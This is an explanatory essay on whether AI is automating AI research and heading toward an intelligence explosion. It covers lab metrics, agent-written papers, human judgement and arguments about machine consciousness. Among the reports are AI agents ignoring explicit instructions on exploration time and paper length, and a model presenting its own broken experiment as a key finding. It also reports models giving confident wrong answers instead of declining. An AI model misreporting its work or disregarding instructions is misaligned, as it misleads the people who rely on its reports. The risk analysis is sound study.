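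By mid-August, OpenAI's research agents were running for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had run for less time in total than humans worked. An agent that spends a day on a dead end adds as much running time as one that makes a discovery, so this is not the same as quadrupling the research staff. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown a great deal too.

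Agents still needed a lot of help. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI's researchers still set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

### Google DeepMind found no acceleration

These numbers don't measure how fast the models themselves are improving. Google DeepMind looked at this more directly in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) and found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but humans remained involved. The news site Decrypt reported that Google's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to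 more computing power and more investment in the organization.

AI wrote at least as large a share of the code at Google as at Anthropic. The Chinese business site Huxiu reports in *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* ("AI has begun to 'self-improve': are we really finished?", 2026) that by September, AI was making 91.3% of the code changes inside DeepMind. Yet only 11.9% of the requests to merge code were fully autonomous, meaning that a person had prompted the AI fewer than three times. So AI can write nearly all of a company's code without noticeably speeding up the company's progress.

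A few weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict the report. In an interview published on 29 November, he said that recursive self-improvement was a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article describes this as AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors. That is assistance, perhaps with some set experiments, and is much less than most people mean by recursive self-improvement.

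Both statements can be true. As ideas get harder to find, AI may be supplying much of the extra effort a lab needs to keep improving at the same rate. DeepMind's progress would then slow down without AI, even though the trend line is straight. The report is therefore good evidence against an explosion in progress at DeepMind by the autumn of 2026, but weak evidence that AI contributes little.

Self-interest may also have shaped both statements. Google had some reason to play down acceleration in a safety report, and its AI chief had some reason to play it up when explaining a run of new products.

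### How eight times the code can change so little

Thorstad's arithmetic about bottlenecks is a case of a standard formula in computing, called Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

For example, if writing code takes up 30% of the time needed to develop a model, and AI makes it eight times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.4 times faster. Making the coding 100 times faster would add little to that, because the other 70% of the work takes as long as before.

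| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share goes 8 times faster | Overall speed-up if it goes 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 4.7 | 9.2 |
| 99% | 7.5 | 50 |

At Anthropic, Claude produces code faster than people can check it, so human code review has become a bottleneck. Anthropic now also has Claude check every proposed change, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Other parts of the work are harder to hand over to AI. Training runs still take time, experiments need computing power, and somebody has to decide what to try next.

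The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, which is a bit pessimistic. If experiments become easy to set up, researchers can run more of them and spend less time choosing between them. But running more experiments uses more computing power, which OpenAI expects to matter more as the other bottlenecks shrink.

The table also shows why the argument about bottlenecks cannot settle the matter by itself: the overall effect depends on how much of AI research AI is good at. Speeding up half the work has little effect overall, but speeding up 99% of it could transform the field.

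### Two papers by AI agents

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, August 2026) tested the parts of AI research that AI is not so good at. The team gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Because nobody had published the answers, the agents could not look them up or remember them from training.

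One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is given new data that no longer resemble the data it learned from. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, further credits for experiments, and full internet access. The original human authors then graded the agents' papers on the conference's scale, from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

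The papers got scores of 2 and 1. One reviewer called the choice of experiments "bizarre". The other objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no such signal existed.

The engineering went very well, though. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The only error the agents failed to fix was a bug in the software that ran them, which the researchers had to patch.

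Most of the failures came from poor judgement. The agents started with reasonable ideas, quite close to those of the human authors, but dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. An AI reviewer checked the agents' drafts and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research.

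Lack of time does not explain the result, even though the agents had only six days and the human authors had spent months on these questions. Both agents used less than half of their AI budget, and one said it was finished hours before the deadline.

The study is limited by its very small sample of two papers and by its graders, who knew that an AI had written what they were reading and had their own ideas about how to answer the question. The choice of model and software may also have affected the results, though Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one of the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. Their result describes the agents of mid-2026 and could go out of date quickly, and they plan to test newer models.

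An AI reviewer that reliably tells good research from bad could supply the score that reinforcement learning needs, and developers could then train agents to do better research. The reviews in the study don't show that AI reviewers can do this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

### How much of AI research has a score?

Anthropic's agents did very well on the safety problem, and Kirgis's agents failed at theirs. The biggest difference is probably that Anthropic's agents could try something, see whether their score improved and try again. Kirgis's agents were trying to understand the personas of language models, and no score could measure whether they had succeeded.

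Anthropic argues that good taste in research may matter less than people think. It says big new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and in between, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI can do most of the work that moves the field forward, even if it never develops that taste.

Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped write the study, disagree. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), they accept that AI can speed up progress on narrow tasks with a clear measure of success, such as making existing systems more efficient, but they do not expect this to lead to broad self-improvement or explosive progress. They also acknowledge that their known position in this debate could have influenced how they carried out the research.

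No measurement yet shows which side is right. Anthropic's view fits the fact that most past efficiency gains came from many small improvements. But those improvements built on earlier inventions such as the transformer. A process that only refines existing designs could move very fast for a while and then run out of improvements to make. That would be enough to produce much better AI, though perhaps not an intelligence explosion.

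### Has any system kept improving itself?

Critics often say that no AI system has kept improving itself without people. Huxiu, writing about DeepMind, argues that people still steer the process and AI only speeds it up. This is accurate as of the end of 2026. Anthropic says of full recursive self-improvement that "we are not there yet", and OpenAI and Google both describe people directing the research.

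Some experiments come closer than others to AI improving itself. In July, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. People were still in charge, however, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that the model's 81-page technical document doesn't mention this work. They also list the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code and keep the versions that score better on programming tests, though parts of its search process stay fixed.

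An AI can get better without getting better at improving itself. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates the agent from the "improver", which is whatever proposes changes, tests them and selects which to keep. Improvement is recursive only if the improver gets better too. For example, a fixed program could try 100 random changes to an agent every night and keep the best one. The agent might improve for months, but the program would get no better at finding changes.

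A rising score alone would therefore not be a convincing demonstration. Researchers could give successive generations of AI the same computing power and no human help, and check whether each one was better than the last at producing further improvements. They would also need to run the test long enough to see whether the gains stopped.

AI could greatly speed up research without making it fully autonomous, so the critics' claim is weaker evidence about the future than it may seem. If AI did 99% of the work a hundred times faster and people did the remaining 1% at their current speed, research would go about 50 times faster. Anyone who waited for a fully autonomous system before taking the possibility seriously would miss most of the acceleration.

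Experts can also draw very different conclusions from the same facts. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports on a workshop about automated AI research. Some observers it describes see the growing use of AI inside the companies as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They worried most often that it would concentrate power and that progress would speed up out of public view.

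Seventeen described a gradual path from AI that helps with programming to AI that makes discoveries by itself. They disagreed about what happens after that. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers see unreleased systems and know more about how the work is changing, but many presumably chose to work there because they expected AI to become very powerful. We therefore can't tell from the difference in opinion which group is right.

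The 25 participants aren't a representative sample of AI researchers, so "20 out of 25" doesn't mean 80% of the field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 14% agreed to take part. They found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and personal connections. People who already think about self-improvement are more likely to consider it urgent. The comparison between academics and company staff rests on only nine academics and seven current employees of leading AI companies. The interviews also took place before nearly all the evidence from 2026.

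Many participants expected companies to keep their best research models for internal use, to avoid helping competitors and to save computing power for their own work. If companies do this, outsiders will have to rely on what they choose to publish about how much AI is speeding up their research.

### Anthropic's delay

Some of the people running these projects now want to slow them down. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to impose safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

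On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Huxiu reports that Amodei also asked the US Congress to require a similar wait of 60 to 90 days for breakthrough models.

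The 14-day wait adds directly to the generation time. It would make a three-month cycle of improvement about 15% longer and double the length of a two-week cycle. By Ord's argument, a fixed wait also rules out a vertical asymptote. It would still allow up to 26 cycles a year, so it would do little to slow anything short of a very fast explosion.

The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The delay affects one training run, while the research around it continues, including Anthropic's smaller-scale work.

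Restricting one AI model can easily shift research to others. In August, after OpenAI put extra security limits on its Astra model, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. According to OpenAI, increases on other models offset about 85% of that drop.

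## How useful is AI without human judgement?

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering for two research papers, but they couldn't tell a good result from a worthless one. Many sceptics expect this division of labour to be permanent. They think an AI is useful only if people choose a problem worth solving, decide what would count as success and check the answer. These decisions matter more as machines become more capable, they argue, because more depends on them. If the sceptics are right, people would still be in charge even if machines became far cleverer than they are today.

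"Judgement" here includes both skills, such as noticing that an experiment is too small to show anything, and choices about what to value, such as how much risk to civilians an army should accept. The sceptical argument is much stronger for these choices than for the skills.

### Data, prediction, judgement and action

The best-developed version of the argument is about war. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide a decision into four parts. Data is information about the world. Prediction fills in missing information, for example by recognizing an object or estimating what will happen next. Judgement is deciding what is worth gaining or avoiding, and action is carrying out the choice. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) made the same case at greater length in *Prediction and Judgment*, published in *International Security*.

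Machine learning makes prediction cheaper. When something gets cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it, so a fall in the price of bread helps butter sellers. Cheaper prediction therefore makes good data more valuable, because predictions from bad data are useless or harmful. It also makes judgement more valuable, because someone still has to decide what to do with a prediction.

Suppose a drone films a lorry that may be carrying a missile launcher, and software estimates the chance p that it is. Let B be the benefit of destroying a launcher and C the harm of hitting a civilian lorry, measured on the same scale. On average, striking is better than holding fire when

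pB > (1 − p)C, which means p > C / (B + C)

A commander who thinks hitting a civilian is 9 times as bad as destroying a launcher is good should strike only if the chance that the target is a launcher is above 90%. For a commander who thinks it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99%. If the software puts the chance at 95%, the two commanders make opposite decisions, although they agree on every fact. Better software could move the estimate to 99.9% or 2%, but it can't determine how to weigh hitting a civilian against destroying a launcher. That depends on what the war is for and what a country is willing to do to win it.

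The software's estimate is also only as good as its data. Suppose 1 in 100 lorries on this road carries a launcher, and the software flags 95% of the launchers and 5% of the ordinary lorries. Out of 10,000 lorries it flags 95 launchers and 495 ordinary lorries, so a flagged lorry is a launcher only about 16% of the time. If the enemy moves most of the launchers to another road, that figure falls further, even though the software is no worse. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect clever opponents to do this deliberately, changing the problem once AI becomes good at solving it.

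Automated prediction also creates more decisions. At the same error rates, analysts who can check 100 lorries a day would flag about six, while software that checks 10,000 would flag 590, and somebody has to decide what to do about each one.

The commander could instead fix B and C in advance and let the machine apply the rule. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that this works when people can state precisely when to act, but they think such cases are rare in war. C might be much higher if the lorry is standing outside a hospital, and B might be close to zero if a ceasefire starts in an hour. They sort military work by how much good data there is and how hard the judgement is:

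| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines can take over, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as in targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

### What if the machine also makes the butter?

This is sound economics as long as machines supply only predictions. Goldfarb and Lindsay said explicitly that they were writing about machine learning as a statistical technique, and that its recent successes were not progress towards automating the human mind. That description was fair in 2020 and mostly still fair in early 2022, before ChatGPT, but it doesn't fit an agent that receives a goal, plans its own experiments and decides when it has finished. The agents in the Kirgis study made these decisions themselves, though they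 made them badly.

Prediction can also replace some of the judgement. A model trained on thousands of past strikes could predict what an experienced commander would decide, in effect estimating B and C from the commander's behaviour. A commander would not have to be asked about the next lorry, but the values would still have come from people, along with their prejudices and mistakes.

The historical evidence doesn't rule this out. Goldfarb and Lindsay point out that machines took over movement and firepower in the industrial era and much information gathering in the digital era, and that after each change armies needed more human work in the remaining parts of a decision. But no machine could do those parts at the time, so the history is weak evidence of what happens when one can.

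### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion from the way societies take up new technology. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and argue that it is a mistake to think of it as a new species. "Normal" doesn't mean unimportant here, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

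In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into products, and getting people and organizations to use them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect the big economic and social effects to take decades even if the methods improve quickly. They also expect people and organizations to keep most of the control, and controlling AI to become a growing part of everyone's job.

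In September 2025 they restated the thesis in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argued that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so many of the limits on its power are outside the technology itself. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though everyone can see the harm caused by the delay in replacing it. An AI can't remove such limits by improving its own design, and this was their main reason for doubting that recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence. They also made two testable predictions: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

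Their latest position has a different emphasis. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still name human and organizational change as the main bottleneck, but they expect AI's abilities to continue improving quickly. They are starting a research organization that will, among other things, run regular tests of progress towards recursive self-improvement, a subject they hardly discussed in 2025, for reasons they gave at the time. They also now stress that bottlenecks can move. For example, if clinical trials hold up new drugs, the next question is whether trials could be faster.

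The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes most of this, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that there are limits on how fast it can progress, and that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals.

Slow adoption would delay AI's effects outside AI companies, but it would not stop AI from getting better, which is what an intelligence explosion requires. A hospital may take twenty years to reorganize around a new system, but the company that built the system can use it for AI research the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect external limits on building AI, such as computing power and the need for real-world data. These limits could slow an explosion, though they are unrelated to human judgement.

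### Six models try to work at Epoch

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has been testing how much of its own work AI can do. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October 2026 round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and Epoch marked the results as it would an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. They would hand a task over to AI only if it met every requirement.

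In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on another six newer models, none of which met the staff standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The one good result was in the analysis of a data centre, where two Claude models worked at the level of a contractor.

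The models' mistakes are more informative than their scores. In October GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to write their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The models tested in November tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they struggled to identify the most important results. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for any plan to have AI check itself.

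All of these are failures of skill. GPT-6 Astra was bad at noticing that the experiment had gone wrong, but its values and its goal for the experiment were no different from those of the people at Epoch.

The result "None of six models on any task" also sounds worse than it is. Before the October results came out, Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes the tasks AI has mastered, the remaining ones will always be tasks it fails. AI can also save a lot of time on a task it fails. If a person needs eight hours to write a report but only three to correct an AI's draft, the AI has saved five hours despite failing the task.

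Epoch AI's results support the sceptics against people who rely on ordinary benchmarks. Its *How close is AI to taking my job* describes GDPval, an expensive and carefully built OpenAI benchmark of realistic job tasks. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, yet AI's economic effects remained muted.

But the trend is against them. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare AI agents' work with a paid professional's on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The best agent's work was at least as good on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out and on 15.8% by July 2026. At Epoch, the top score rose by 17 points in less than a month, though this shows progress only if the October and November tests were equally hard.

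Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, thinks AI already shows some judgement. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) gave an AI model one vague request to make something impressive. He thought the resulting video showed creativity and judgement at about the level of a human expert. But he also found important areas where the model fell well behind people, and he found these gaps harder to describe than before because they were no longer simple errors.

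### Guessing

Good judgement includes knowing when you don't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. The firm takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and counts how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) puts the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

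Suppose two models each get 60 out of 100 questions right. If the first answers 59% of the other 40 incorrectly and declines the rest, it gives about 24 wrong answers, which is 28% of all its answers. If the second answers only 4% of them incorrectly, it gives one or two wrong answers, which is less than 3% of its total. You could rely on the second model for most purposes, but you would have to check nearly everything from the first.

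A low rate doesn't prove good judgement, since a model that refused every question would score 0%. But the difference between 59% and 4% is large for models released within a few months of each other. It suggests that guessing depends heavily on how a company trains its model and is not a fixed limitation of the technology.

### 372 problems

The best evidence against the sceptics comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had been working on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. Nobody therefore guided it on most of them once it had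 started.

The model therefore made progress on about 9% of the problems. That is a remarkable amount of output for research mathematics, though a 91% failure rate would be unacceptable in an employee. In early December, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, compared with a previous record of four in a year.

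People contributed their judgement beforehand. Mathematicians had worked out which questions were interesting and stated them precisely, and somebody chose the 4,000 problems. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, people can specify this kind of judgement in advance, so a machine can apply it thousands of times.

A person was much more closely involved in proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). He had guided the company's AI, Claude, through much of the work, but Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

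AI may be able to do the easier problems alone and still need a person for the hardest, but one case can't show this, because we don't know how far Claude would have got without him. His description suggests that he contributed most to choosing the approach and least to completing the proof. The division of labour is the same in AI research, except that here Claude's part included work that mathematicians had failed to do for more than 160 years.

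### Why a proof checker helps so much

The Riemann proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from the definitions and earlier steps. Reading it at one line a second, without sleep, would take a person more than six months. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Nobody had to trust Claude or understand its ideas to know that the proof was right.

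A reliable check also makes a low success rate tolerable. Suppose that an AI has a 1% chance of solving a problem each time it tries, and that the attempts are independent. After 300 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

Suppose an AI produces 300 answers to a problem and about three are good. With a proof checker, you can test them all and keep whichever one passes. Without one, you need a very good judge to find the good answers. Automatic checking therefore replaces much of the judgement you would otherwise need, and developers can use the same check to train the next model.

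A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes the statement somebody typed in, but people still have to decide whether that statement means what they think it means. OpenAI appointed physicists to examine its AI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces inside atomic nuclei. They affirmed the computer-checked version while the 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased, according to Linford (2026), *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*.

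The Xena Project notes in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that only about 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with code that a computer could check. That leaves almost 400 for people to read, which would take one specialist more than seven years if each paper took a week. This fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's economics, since people who can check proofs have become more valuable as proofs have become easier to produce. But machines are learning to check proofs too. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*, reports that Anthropic used AI to build a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

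Outside mathematics and programming, checking AI's work is slower and more expensive. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 helped design 322 proteins that a laboratory then made and tested, and 35 of them attached to their targets (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*). That 11% success rate is about the same as in mathematics, but each attempt takes laboratory time, so nobody can run a million of them.

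Many important decisions can't be tested, or can be tested only once and too late. A general can't fight the same war 300 times and keep the best result. Such decisions are usually judged by human experts, whose opinions are often unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which two committees of the NeurIPS conference reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of the papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. An AI that learned from such reviewers would be learning from very inconsistent judgments. The inconsistency also makes it hard to say how far AI is behind people.

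### Now, never or not allowed

"AI needs human judgement" could mean that AI lacks judgement now, that it can't acquire it, or that people should keep making the decisions however capable AI becomes. Sceptics often give evidence that AI currently lacks judgement, but draw conclusions that would follow only if AI could never acquire it.

The claim about the present is mostly true of open-ended work. Kirgis's agents made poor choices about research. They also ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore and how long their papers could be, so neither paper would have met the conference's formal requirements. The claim is much less true of mathematics, and it could soon be out of date in other fields.

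The claim that AI can't acquire judgement has much less support. The best evidence for it is that people develop judgement through experience, and current models seem bad at learning from it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described a test in July in which models repeatedly play a complicated board game, Earthborne Rangers. Epoch saw little sign that they learned from earlier games. The lack of automatic checks is another obstacle.

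Neither obstacle looks permanent. Companies can train a new model on the old one's mistakes, even if the old one learned nothing from them. Between November 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's models got somewhat better at choosing the next step in research. Experts also disagree about what is missing. The summary of the Kirgis study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, mentions that some of its co-authors think the agents lack creativity, while others think they got stuck on an early conclusion and couldn't use feedback. The second problem sounds easier to fix.

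Being more intelligent doesn't give a machine the right to choose values. Even if it could learn what people care about and apply it more consistently than they do, the question of who should decide how much a civilian's life counts would remain. This is an argument for people keeping that decision, but it doesn't show that a machine would be unable to make it.

Of the three claims, only the claim that AI can't acquire judgement would by itself put a lasting limit on an intelligence explosion. People could still supply the judgement, and keeping them in the loop would cap the speed of research, but the cap might be very high. By Amdahl's law, if judgement took up only a hundredth of researchers' time and machines did the rest almost instantly, research could go a hundred times faster. AI lacks judgement today, and for as long as it does, it can't run the whole research cycle alone.

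Leaving judgement to people could slow or stop an intelligence explosion, but only if the people in charge choose to do so. A compulsory human review of every new model would lengthen each cycle, as Anthropic's 14-day wait does, but competition would push companies to shorten it. War creates the same pressure to shorten reviews. The commander with 590 flagged lorries and a ten-hour shift has about a minute for each. Goldfarb and Lindsay worry that spreading judgement across an organization can make everyone responsible, and therefore no one. Something similar could happen to the commander, who would still approve every strike but would mostly be trusting the software.

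## Does a machine have to be conscious to surpass or endanger people?

The other common sceptical reply is that machines aren't conscious, and that a machine which never becomes conscious is only a tool. The Terminator films make this inference seem natural, because Skynet becomes dangerous when it becomes self-aware. Whether the inference holds depends on what "conscious" means, and people use the word for at least four different things.

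Phenomenal consciousness is having experiences, such as the pain of a toothache. Understanding is grasping what something means. Someone can behave correctly without understanding, like the small child who laughs at a joke she doesn't understand in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, by the computer scientist Mark Bishop. Self-monitoring is keeping track of your own state, as a laptop does when it measures its temperature and slows down to avoid overheating. Goal-directed behaviour is acting in ways that tend to produce a particular result and adjusting to obstacles. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* gives the example of a heat-seeking missile.

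A newborn baby presumably feels pain but understands almost nothing, and hardly anyone thinks a laptop feels heat. So a system can have experience, understanding or goal-directed behaviour without having the others. A singularity that endangers people clearly requires goal-directed behaviour, but it is much less clear that it requires experience.

### The Chinese room

The American philosopher John Searle published the most famous argument against machine understanding in 1980. He imagined himself locked in a room with a book of instructions in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he can't read. He looks up the shapes, follows the instructions and passes out other shapes. The instructions are so good that his answers look like those of a native speaker, yet he doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer running a program does the same thing, so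 running a program can never be enough for understanding.

The usual objection is that Searle is one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the book and his notes, might understand Chinese, just as a brain understands things that no single neuron does. Searle answered that he could memorize the book, do all the work in his head and still not understand Chinese.

Philosophers still disagree about who won this exchange. Scale is one reason to distrust intuitions about what the system in the thought experiment would or wouldn't understand. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers needs roughly 200 billion steps of arithmetic for each word or part of a word. At one step a second, the man in the room would take more than 6,000 years to produce each one.

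Searle thought a machine might be conscious if it duplicated whatever it is about the brain that causes consciousness, but that a simulation of the brain would not be enough. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes his comparison with hearts. An artificial heart pumps blood because it duplicates what real hearts do, while a computer model of a heart doesn't pump any.

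But some processes still happen when they are simulated. A simulated pocket calculator really adds. The dispute is about whether consciousness is more like pumping or more like adding. Planning is clearly like adding, because a plan for breaking into a bank's computers works just as well if the planner was only simulating thought.

### Searle's review of *Superintelligence*

In October 2014 Searle reviewed Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and told readers not to worry. He agreed that a person could program robots to kill everyone in sight, but he thought it unrealistic that superintelligent computers would set out to destroy us on their own, because "the machinery has no beliefs, desires, and motivations". He accepted that only behaviour matters when a computer flies a plane or plays chess. But he argued that fear of a malicious machine makes sense only if the malice is real, and that real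 malice requires consciousness.

The argument relies on Searle's distinction between things that exist whatever anyone thinks, such as mountains, and things that exist only because of people's attitudes, such as money. He put the information in computers in the second category. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle had reviewed in the same article, wrote in to complain. Searle replied in The New York Review of Books that all information depends on conscious minds, and exists either in conscious thought or in derivative forms such as books and computers. On this view, a computer has a goal only in the sense that people describe it as having one.

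Machines may have goals only because people describe them that way, but that gives people very little protection. A missile still hits its target when nobody is there to describe it as having a goal.

Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, thinks Searle is wrong to say that if you try to build an artificial brain and get the inner processes wrong, the resulting behaviour "is irrelevant". That standard is reasonable for someone who wants to create a mind, but behaviour is what matters to someone worried about being harmed. Hibbard points out that Google worked hard to make its self-driving cars safe, and a car doesn't need malice to run someone over.

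Searle was also attacking a claim that Bostrom hadn't made. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) quotes Bostrom as saying that his definition of superintelligence is "noncommittal regarding qualia", meaning subjective experiences. A footnote in Bostrom's book adds that a machine could have "true intentionality", or thoughts that are really about something, but that this seems irrelevant to the book's concerns. Searle's review mentioned neither the definition nor the footnote.

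### Rooks on the c-file

Searle even denied that IBM's Deep Blue had literally played chess against Garry Kasparov, because Kasparov knew he was playing chess and Deep Blue was not conscious of anything. If Searle is right, Deep Blue won the match without being conscious.

In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues that a machine could endanger people without being conscious. He starts from Searle's admission that a computer could in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Such a duplicate must contain something that does the job desires do in a person. Häggström calls these structures "z-desires", with the z standing for "zombie". A person can form a new desire that Manchester United should win the league, or that humanity should be wiped out. Unless Searle takes back his admission, he has to accept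 that the duplicate can form the matching z-desires and will act on them in the same way.

Häggström's other example is chess programs that tune themselves by playing many fast games against versions of themselves. Such a program might learn to put a high value on having both rooks on the c-file in certain pawn structures. It will then keep moving its rooks there, although no programmer told it to. It has only a z-desire to do so, not a real desire, but this makes no difference to its opponent.

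The chess program's plan for its rooks is also partly a counterexample to Bishop's claim that any apparent goal in a robot at best reflects what its designer wanted. The claim is true of the program's overall aim of winning, but not of its plan for the rooks. Sometimes a machine does things that nobody wanted. MIRI cites the trading firm Knight Capital, whose faulty software made millions of trades in 45 minutes in 2012 and lost $440 million.

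Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, makes the same point with a thought experiment in *Human Compatible*. Suppose you analyse a program and find that it will form and carry out a plan to destroy the human race. If somebody then tells you that the program will also be conscious when it runs, your prediction stays the same, because you based it on the code. Russell concludes that "it's competence, not consciousness, that matters".

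The thought experiment is convincing, but Russell also claims that no behaviour requires consciousness, shortly after saying that we know nothing about consciousness. If we know nothing about it, we can't be sure that every ability is possible without it. The thought experiment doesn't depend on his claim, because anyone who predicts what a program will do from its code has already accounted for any effect consciousness might have.

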